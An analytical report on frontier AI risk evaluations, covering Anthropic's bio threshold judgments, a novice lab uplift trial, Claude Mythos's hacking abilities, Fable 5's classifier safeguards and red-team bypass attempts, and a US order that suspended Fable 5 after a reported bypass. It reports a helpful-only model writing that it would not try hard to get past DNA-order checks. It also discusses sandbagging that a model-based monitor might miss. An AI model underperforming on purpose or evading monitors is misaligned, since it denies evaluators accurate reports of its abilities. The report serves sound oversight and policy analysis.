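Removing a model's refusals does not guarantee its best performance. On one virology task in 2025, the finished Claude 4 models scored higher than the helpful-only versions Anthropic had prepared for testing. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for the expert probing, the uplift trials and the automated CB-1 tests. It expected this version's dangerous abilities to be broadly similar to the final model's, but didn't compare the two directly.

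The CB-2 judgment relied on tests of different versions of the model. The plant biology exercise and the Dyno tests, which gave some of the strongest signs that the model had crossed the threshold, used the final Mythos 5. Much of the evidence of weak ideas and poor judgment came from the expert probing and the uplift trials, which used the earlier version. The plant biology exercise showed some of the same weaknesses, so the CB-2 judgment doesn't rest on the earlier version alone. Still, comparing the two versions directly on even a few tasks would have removed doubt about whether the earlier version's results apply to the final one.

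The helpful-only version was also not always willing to help. Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 2,440 test records for signs of refusal, deliberate error or low effort, including 1,700 from biological tests on the helpful-only version. A researcher then read the nine records that scored above a set level. In six, the helpful-only version had considered refusing and then gone ahead. In two, it had written that it would not try too hard to get past the checks on DNA orders. In the last, which was harmless, the model had declined to cheat on a programming test.

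Anthropic thinks this hesitation had little effect on its conclusions. The version usually completed the tasks despite its stated doubts, and it openly reported the limits of its answers, so a human expert would have noticed any reluctance and could have overcome it. The most important tests were also harmless in themselves and gave the model little reason to hold back. These are good reasons to doubt that refusals distorted the overall result. They are weaker evidence against deliberate sandbagging, because the check for it relied on another Claude model finding signs in the written record, and a model that held back without leaving such signs would have passed.

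### Novices in a real laboratory

Written tests can also overstate a model's capability, since a plan that earns high marks may still fail in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. Assessors did not know which group had produced the samples.

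The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed them, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within what chance would produce. Opus 4 was among the models available, and in Anthropic's planning trial it had multiplied participants' scores by about two and a half. Although the two studies measured different things, written plans in one and successful laboratory work in the other, a large benefit in planning need not carry over to laboratory work.

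The AI group did better on some other measures. On cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a statistical model built after the trial to pool all the tasks, the AI group's likely success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI slightly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

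The range is so wide because very few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, used by beginners in this way, but poor evidence against a moderate effect.

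The trial also doesn't show how much Mythos 5 would help. Participants struggled most with the AI on DNA assembly, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Mythos 5's results on sequence design suggest that this may now be less of an obstacle, though only another laboratory trial could confirm it. Other obstacles may have more to do with the format of the help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and heavier users did no better at cell culture than light users.

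The study also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. Because the participants were novices, the trial is much more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2, which concerns what a well-funded team of scientists could do.

### Objections to the tests and to the response

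Ho and Berg, who make the most thorough case against tests of this kind, argue that a low score on a public set of questions is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, because the questions leave out much of the real work. By mid-2025, models scored close to the maximum on most of these sets. Developers' private tests might be better, but companies published too little about how they ran and graded them for outsiders to tell. Some of this secrecy keeps dangerous information from spreading, but it is harder to see why companies should withhold the range of possible scores. Companies also have a reason to test lightly, since an alarming result brings extra work and delay. Ho and Berg therefore suggest that tests by outside bodies may deserve more trust.

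Ho and Berg discuss, but don't fully accept, the more sceptical view that physical skill and equipment are the real barriers and that chatbots change neither. Well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but many people already have access to one, and virologists don't generally treat hands-on skill as much more important than the other barriers. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that Opus 4 could enable an amateur, but that Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections because the tests couldn't rule it out. Hong and colleagues' results have since strengthened the sceptical view for novices using the models of that period. Those results don't make the 2025 precaution a mistake, because Anthropic had to decide before the trial began.

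Reliance on small panels of experts is a bigger problem for the newer threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* argues that most of the CB-2 finding depends on people judging the model's ideas and strategic sense, and that fewer than ten experts may have done so, with only three on chemistry. Automated tests would give more data, but they cannot yet measure originality or judgment, the qualities in dispute. Larger panels and published disagreements between reviewers would help more than another set of questions the model can pass.

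Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objects to the threshold itself in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He argues that the revised definition counts only whether a model can replace scarce experts, and ignores other ways it could help someone produce a new weapon. Anthropic's own finding that Mythos 5 could materially improve an expert team's chances supports him. Anthropic chose to restrict the model on biology anyway, but a developer that did only what such a threshold required could have released the same model without the extra classifiers.

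In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complains that those classifiers send users to the weaker model for a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions. Anthropic acknowledges that it put wide coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable 5 sooner, and has promised to narrow the filters. Until it does, some students and researchers with harmless questions will get the weaker model because the tests could not settle whether the threshold was crossed.

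## Claude Mythos: withheld in April 2026, released with safeguards in June

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. It offered the model only to selected organisations that would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Nine weeks later, it put a slightly stronger successor on general sale. The successor was at least as good at hacking, but Anthropic had built classifiers that it thought would stop most users from using that ability.

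### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos Preview could find zero-days (flaws unknown to the program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers with little human direction. In many cases, it could also write an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* reports that the model had found thousands of zero-days by the time of the announcement.

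Ordinary hacking tests had become too easy to measure this. The model solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic took from a public benchmark, in all ten tries. Anthropic developed a harder test with Mozilla, using a version of the Firefox browser with flaws that Mozilla has since fixed. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and had to turn one into an attack that ran code the model chose. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded in about 71% of 250 trials. Almost all its successes relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences, so the score greatly overstates the model's chance of breaking into a real user's computer. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

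The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the biggest improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but one success is enough to show that a model can finish the simulation.

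The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* notes that the simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring. The model also started with access to the network. Anthropic concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small company networks with weak security from start to finish. In other outside tests, the model failed to complete an attack on simulated industrial equipment, and it found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs. However, the model was still improving at the largest amount of computation the testers allowed.

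### Project Glasswing

Finding flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers, so Anthropic planned to give defenders a head start through a trusted-access programme called Project Glasswing. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. In early June it expanded the programme to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, reportedly including Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026).

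The partners agreed to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them for three kinds of activity: prohibited uses that rarely have a legitimate purpose, such as writing computer worms; high-risk work that has some legitimate purposes, such as developing exploits; and usually harmless work that could be misused, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic did not block any of it, because defenders may need all these abilities.

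Protection therefore depended on choosing trustworthy partners and noticing misuse quickly. Both are easier with 50 organisations than with 200, because each new partner adds employees who could abuse their access or have it stolen. The new organisations had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could use the model.

In a passage of the announcement quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic said that before offering such a model to everyone, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. This left open the possibility of a general release once the safeguards were good enough.

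### No formal threshold required the restriction

Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model was not based on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. The policy does have thresholds for biological weapons, but Anthropic thought the risk of catastrophe from them would remain low even with a general release of Mythos Preview.

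The Frontier Compliance Framework, which does cover cyberattacks, has two tiers. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack, but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model can run whole operations by itself, develop new offensive methods, and adapt to stay inside a target's systems. In June, Anthropic placed the successor, Mythos 5, in Tier 1, although it matched or beat Mythos Preview on all the company's internal cyber tests. Mythos Preview is therefore unlikely to have reached Tier 2. Anthropic says it chose to add the extra cyber blocks to the public version even though the model was only in Tier 1.

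Anthropic was thus stricter than its written policies required, both in April and in June. This showed good judgment, but it also suggests a weakness in the tiers. The gap between them is wide, and a model that can take over a weakly defended network without help, but has not invented new methods of attack, falls between them. Because the restriction was voluntary, Anthropic also did not have to pass a published test before lifting it. Outsiders could read the evidence for the new safeguards but could not check it against a standard fixed in advance.

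### Was the danger overstated, or the restriction commercial?

The danger was arguably less exceptional than the restriction suggested. Mythos Preview did not differ significantly from other recent leading models on individual hacking tasks, according to *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate* (2026), a news article on the British results. OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 later completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview's first result.

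The case for taking the danger seriously rests on the model's ability to carry out many tasks in sequence, because real intrusions require dozens of linked steps. Mythos Preview improved most in this area. The AI Security Institute had been running the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare models directly. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes the institute as saying that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete the simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10.

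GPT-5.5's result weakens the case for a long restriction more than the case that the models are dangerous. If two companies' models can take over the same network, the ability is real, but withholding one of them does little to keep it from attackers. Releasing Mythos Preview therefore added less risk once GPT-5.5 was on sale. A short restriction could still have given defenders time to repair flaws. Willison found the security risks credible and thought this was a reasonable trade-off.

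The restriction may also have suited Anthropic commercially. Calling a model too powerful to sell is good publicity, and after their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* remarks on how quickly the company went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. On the other hand, Anthropic gave up sales to the general public for two months and offered a lot of free use.

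None of this establishes Anthropic's motives, and a company can profit from a restriction that is also justified. The British tests were not designed to examine motives. *That Mythos moment*, an account of the dispute by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, explains that the institute's job was to find out whether the model was really a step up and where the risk lay.

### One model in two forms

On 9 June, Anthropic released the new model as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to everyone. It offered Mythos 5 to existing users of Mythos Preview, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*.

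Fable 5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic. A probe is a small program that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a second classifier, which is a separate language model trained for the purpose, checks it. The system combines both results to decide whether to block.

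Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added versions resembling the bypasses it worried about most and attacks generated by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because these allow the most widespread abuse. The system also blocks some work that could be either offensive or defensive.

A programmer might use Fable 5 to repair an online shop, then ask for a working attack on the shop's payment software. The probe should detect the change of subject and send the conversation to the second classifier. If the system blocks Fable 5 from answering, the result depends on how the programmer is using the model. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the programmer sees a notice of the switch. Companies that connect their own software to Fable 5 get an error message with a reason by default,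 but can choose to have another model answer. In some other Anthropic products, the switch is automatic and users cannot turn it off.

Switching to Opus 4.8 means that someone whose harmless question is flagged by mistake still gets an answer. It also means that the public system is only as safe as Opus 4.8 on the tasks it hands over. Anthropic's own results show that Axios overstates Opus 4.8's limits when it reports that the model lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

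### Results with the safeguards off

Anthropic ran its cyber capability evaluations on Mythos 5 without these classifiers. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and its fix, and tries to build an exploit. The test has 16 stages, called capability flags, from reaching the flawed code to taking full control of what the program runs. These stages show how far a model gets even if it doesn't finish.

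| Test | Measure | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Capability flags captured | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Trials with a working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where the model caused a crash or better | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets where it gained some control over memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| CyberGym | Known flaws reproduced at first try | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |

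In CyberGym, the model receives a description of a known flaw and must trigger it. In OSS-Fuzz, it must find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software without hints. Opus 4.8 is not far behind Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but on Firefox, Mythos 5 produces a working exploit ten times as often. The two models differ mainly in their ability to turn a flaw into an attack. A company that looked only at CyberGym might have concluded that the new model needed no new safeguards. GPT-5.5 captured 34% of the flags on ExploitBench, so on this test at least, Mythos 5 was well ahead of what the public could already buy from OpenAI.

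The AI Security Institute found that early versions of Mythos 5 were about as capable as Mythos Preview. These versions completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts but failed on the industrial equipment. The institute also tried a new simulated network with basic defences, such as anti-virus software on every machine. No model completed it, although Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other. The network still had nobody responding to the attack, so the result is only weak evidence of how the models would perform against a company whose security staff would notice an intruder and act.

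### What a flag after 27 turns proves

Anthropic also found that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, after an average of 27 turns. A turn is one step of the exchange between the model and its test environment, and each attempt could last up to 300 turns.

This is good evidence that someone who openly uses Fable 5 to build exploits will almost always trigger the classifiers eventually, but weaker evidence that they will do so in time. The user would gain little before the switch to Opus 4.8 if the model spent its first 27 turns reading code and setting up tools, but the switch would come too late if the model had already completed the hardest stages. Anthropic does not report how many of the 16 stages the model had completed when the first flag came. The average could also combine attempts that the safeguards flagged on the second turn with others that they flagged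 on the hundredth.

The average flag came within the first tenth of the 300 allowed turns. This is weak evidence that flags came early in the work, because a successful attempt may have needed far fewer turns. The share of useful work done after the flag would be more informative.

Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 offers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. It bases this on how consistently the classifiers respond, and reports no cyber scores for Fable 5. The conclusion is plausible but doesn't quite follow, because Opus 4.8 might do better when it takes over a task that a stronger model has begun. Running the benchmark on Fable 5 with the switch active would have settled the point.

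The ExploitBench result also says nothing about users who try to hide what they are doing.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

Anthropic gave most of its testers a set of realistic attack tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete. This was a sensible choice because any failure would then likely be due to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. Anthropic distinguishes bypasses that work for a single task from universal ones, which unlock most or all cyber tasks. It is more concerned about universal bypasses because an attacker with one can do a lot of damage without finding another.

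Its own automated attacker, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7, could send up to 400 messages and go back to an earlier point when blocked. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. The new classifiers were much harder to get past. Opus 4.8's own safeguards failed on most of the tasks, so it is a safer substitute mainly because it is less capable.

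Results from outside testers varied with their skill, time and access:

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reward programme | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two single-task bypasses, none universal |
| Private reward programme | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | One working Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, no universal bypass |
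| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on a ransomware task | No bypass |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |

The 100,000 attempts are less conclusive than they sound. Unlike Anthropic's own attacker, participants in the reward programmes could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Most of the attempts also targeted a different model, with a probe trained specifically for that model. Anthropic acknowledges all these limits.

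The British result deserves more weight. The institute's testers needed only a few hours to devise a new bypass that produced answers to single questions about offensive hacking. After roughly two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of malicious work with tools, but they could not reliably extract a long attack from start to finish. Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known bypasses on the same kind of single question and got no harmful answers.

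The institute warned that its results were interim and that the time it took was not a fair measure of the safeguards' strength, partly because it was still adapting its methods to long tasks. Anthropic released Fable 5 before the institute had finished testing, which was the most demanding outside test. Anthropic could have waited for the final results, but that would have delayed a product for which it had already gathered a lot of evidence.

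Anthropic concluded that breaking the safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and promised to update them quickly if a universal bypass became public. Withstanding attack for days is a modest goal for a system on general release, where attackers have months, so the safeguards' value depends on how quickly Anthropic notices and fixes a bypass. Later in June, a US government order suspended Fable 5 after a reported bypass.

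Anthropic has since published a framework that rates a bypass on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much effort an attack then takes, and how easily others can find it. In the September system card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it knows of no bypass of any Fable model that rates as critical on this scale. The scale is more useful than a count of bypasses, because a bypass that works on only one textbook exercise matters far less than one that works on every task.

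### The cost to legitimate users

The classifiers also block some harmless requests. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that the system might send some legitimate security and scientific work to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions would be unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

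The average understates how often the safeguards interrupt people who ask about security or biology, because most users never do. If a tenth of all sessions concerned these subjects, the safeguards could interrupt almost half of them and still leave 95% of all sessions uninterrupted. This may especially frustrate security professionals, because defending a system often requires the same work as attacking it. Anthropic told them to use Opus 4.8 through its Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users wider permissions, but Opus 4.8 was weaker than the model they were paying double for.

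Some of Fable 5's new classifiers detect activity that has little to do with attacks or weapons. One detects distillation, in which a competitor uses a model's answers to train its own, and another detects work on building advanced AI models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 at first gave worse answers to requests related to building advanced models. Two days after launch, Anthropic revised the system card to describe a switch to an Opus model instead. A switch that users can see is easier to defend than a quiet loss of quality, because with the latter users could not tell a safeguard from a bad answer.

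The safeguards have become more precise since then. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another DeepLearning.AI item, reports that Claude Opus 5, from July, falls back to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does. Fable 5.1, from September, blocks less defensive work than Fable 5 did at launch and lets anyone search for flaws in source code. It still refuses to search for them in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which most software is sold. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The rule will still inconvenience researchers who examine commercial products without the maker's help.

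Trusted access has widened too. When Anthropic released Fable 5, Penn had no timetable for a standard way to apply for Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, by late November security teams and life scientists could apply for the latest version through two verification programmes, and it cost about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview. Anthropic keeps these users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, with an exception for some security customers. The programmes are most useful to people whose employer or institution can vouch for them. Hobbyists and independent researchers also find flaws that need repair, but they have a harder time proving that they are trustworthy.

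### A manipulation score in the threshold's range

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also has two tiers for harmful manipulation. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the practical steps in setting up an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to form relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

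For the September release, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on simulated social media platforms. The model had to run two campaigns, one to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and one to inflame divisions within a country. Each lasted several weeks, while the platforms banned the model's accounts and limited its activity. Anthropic ran each campaign eight times at the hardest level. The median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. Mythos 5 had scored 24.0 and 23.5.

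Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive, for two reasons. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer distinguish between levels of ability near the threshold. Claude models also simulated the targets, so the test could not show whether real people would trust the model or keep their new beliefs.

The second reason is much stronger than the first. Tier 2 is partly about effects on people, and nobody had measured those effects. A test with a low ceiling, by contrast, makes it hard to tell how far a model has gone past the threshold, but gives no reason to think it has fallen short. Anthropic is developing a more realistic test and says it is continuing to improve its safeguards. It also notes that the fully trained versions refused to run either campaign, which is reassuring about plain requests but not about attempts to bypass the refusals.

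In 2025, Anthropic added stricter biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. It treated uncertainty differently with Mythos 5.1, which it did not classify as Tier 2 because it could not confirm that the model had crossed a threshold. It released the public version, Fable 5.1, while the better test was still in development.

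## The US order that suspended Fable 5 after a reported bypass

Three days after Fable 5 went on general sale, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to it or to Mythos 5. Officials acted on a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Officials saw the bypass as a route to Mythos 5's hacking ability, while Anthropic said the bypass gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, calls the order the first government intervention to make a company suspend general access to a model.

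### From release to return

Anthropic released both versions on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Thursday, Amazon told White House officials about the bypass, and the order reached Anthropic on Friday at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

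On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, but restoring it first makes sense because a short list of known organisations is easier to supervise than the public. It is harder to see why a bypass of Fable 5 justified suspending Mythos 5, because the approved users of Mythos 5 already had the abilities that Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to block.

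The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests the most likely legal basis was a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly sent such letters about chip exports to particular buyers in China. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national anywhere. Nationality was a poor guide to the danger, since an American criminal could use a bypass as easily as a foreign one. The order also shut out security teams in allied countries.

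Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported bypass and promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, along with prompt notice of serious bypasses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. It isn't clear whether the classifier or the promises mattered more to him.

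### Conflicting accounts of 11 and 12 June

David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the government's version in a post on X, reported by Fortune (2026). He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the government issued the order reluctantly. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) includes a similar account from an official, who said that staff had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model.

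Amazon's only public comment was that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. Two people familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that Amazon had promptly notified Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to mention the bypass on a call already arranged about something else. According to Axios' sources, however, Amazon called officials specifically to share its report, and at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from a suspension.

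A person at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and would not describe the threat. Another source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection. Anthropic said in a statement, reprinted in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), that the order gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass.

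The two sides disagree mainly about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it had a good idea which bypass was at issue, but it may not have known why officials considered the bypass so serious. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February after an earlier dispute. The published accounts don't confirm this suspicion, but it was hard to dispel because the government didn't explain its reasons.

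### Did the public have Mythos 5's abilities?

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. This showed that the safeguards had failed on some requests, but not how much of Mythos 5's ability the researchers had reached, because a very capable model can also do easy tasks.

Anthropic therefore tested whether weaker models could do the same. It reports that many of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic had already said in June that the flaws it had seen demonstrated were minor and previously known.

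This comparison addresses marginal risk, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model had or how much guidance it received. A flaw is much easier to find when you know where to look. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it is good evidence that Amazon's results did not require a model as strong as Mythos 5, but it doesn't show that the same bypass would have failed on harder tasks.

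The government may have been concerned about those harder tasks. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. On this view, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws matters little, because someone who gets past its safeguards reaches a less dangerous model. A partial bypass can also be improved with more work, as the UK's AI Security Institute had found when it tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. That possibility was a good reason to investigate Amazon's bypass urgently, but it was not evidence that the bypass had already unlocked the model's most dangerous abilities.

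A better test would have used tasks on which the models differ widely, such as Anthropic's Firefox test. If Fable 5 with the bypass had built working exploits about as often as Mythos 5, the public would have had roughly the unguarded model's ability on that task. If it had only roughly matched Opus 4.8, Anthropic's position would have been much stronger. Anthropic's account of the episode includes no such test.

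### Who checked Anthropic's claims

Anthropic says it reviewed Amazon's report and evidence for two weeks with the government, Amazon and other partners, but it describes the comparison with weaker models as its own testing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* and ITPro both repeat the result from Anthropic's post, so they do not independently confirm it.

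Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents. She also said the model had given the kind of help defenders need. Her opinion carries some weight because she had read the evidence, but she did not repeat the comparison herself, and Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

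According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic has summarised their view fairly, it is awkward for the government, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order and its verdict covers the safeguards in place at the time. However, the verdict doesn't confirm the comparison with weaker models, because safeguards can be very hard to break in general and still let something valuable through once.

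Later outside testing also favoured Fable 5. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards held. The report came out in late July, after Anthropic had added the new classifier, so it is weaker evidence about the version that the government suspended.

### What the new classifier blocks

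Anthropic calls the Amazon bypass a borderline case, because Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless. In a document published after the model's return, Anthropic divides cyber requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk work that both attackers and security professionals do, such as developing exploits
- low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can already find
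- benign work, such as debugging

The classifiers are meant to stop everything in the first two groups. They also stop much of the low-risk work and some benign work, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A bypass that unlocks only work in this margin gives an attacker little, so Anthropic considers it less serious than one that unlocks even a single dangerous behaviour.

This explanation fits the flaws that Fable 5 identified better than it fits the code the model wrote. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says in the document that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The demonstration therefore looks like a small failure of the main safeguards, not just of the margin around them. The code would still have been of little use to an attacker if Haiku 4.5 could also produce it.

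Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic says that this model, among others, could find the same flaws and reproduce the demonstration. A user who triggers the classifier may therefore get much the same result from Opus 4.8, unless that model's own safeguards block the request. The classifier could still be worthwhile if it stops people from developing the technique to work on harder tasks.

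Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no figure for the increase, which can't be worked out from the 99% figure. If one coding request in 10,000 used the technique and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would block about 100 harmless requests for each one it was built to stop.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that the model would not answer basic biology questions. The biology complaints probably concern other classifiers, since Anthropic built the new classifier for a cyber technique. Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding would go to Opus 4.8 and said it would work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

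### A scale for rating bypasses

Anthropic objected to a recall over one narrow bypass, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The company thinks every safeguard the industry now uses is vulnerable to narrow bypasses. If so, a rule requiring withdrawal after any bypass would take every model off the market. Developers and governments would need a way to decide which bypasses are serious, and in June they had not agreed on one.

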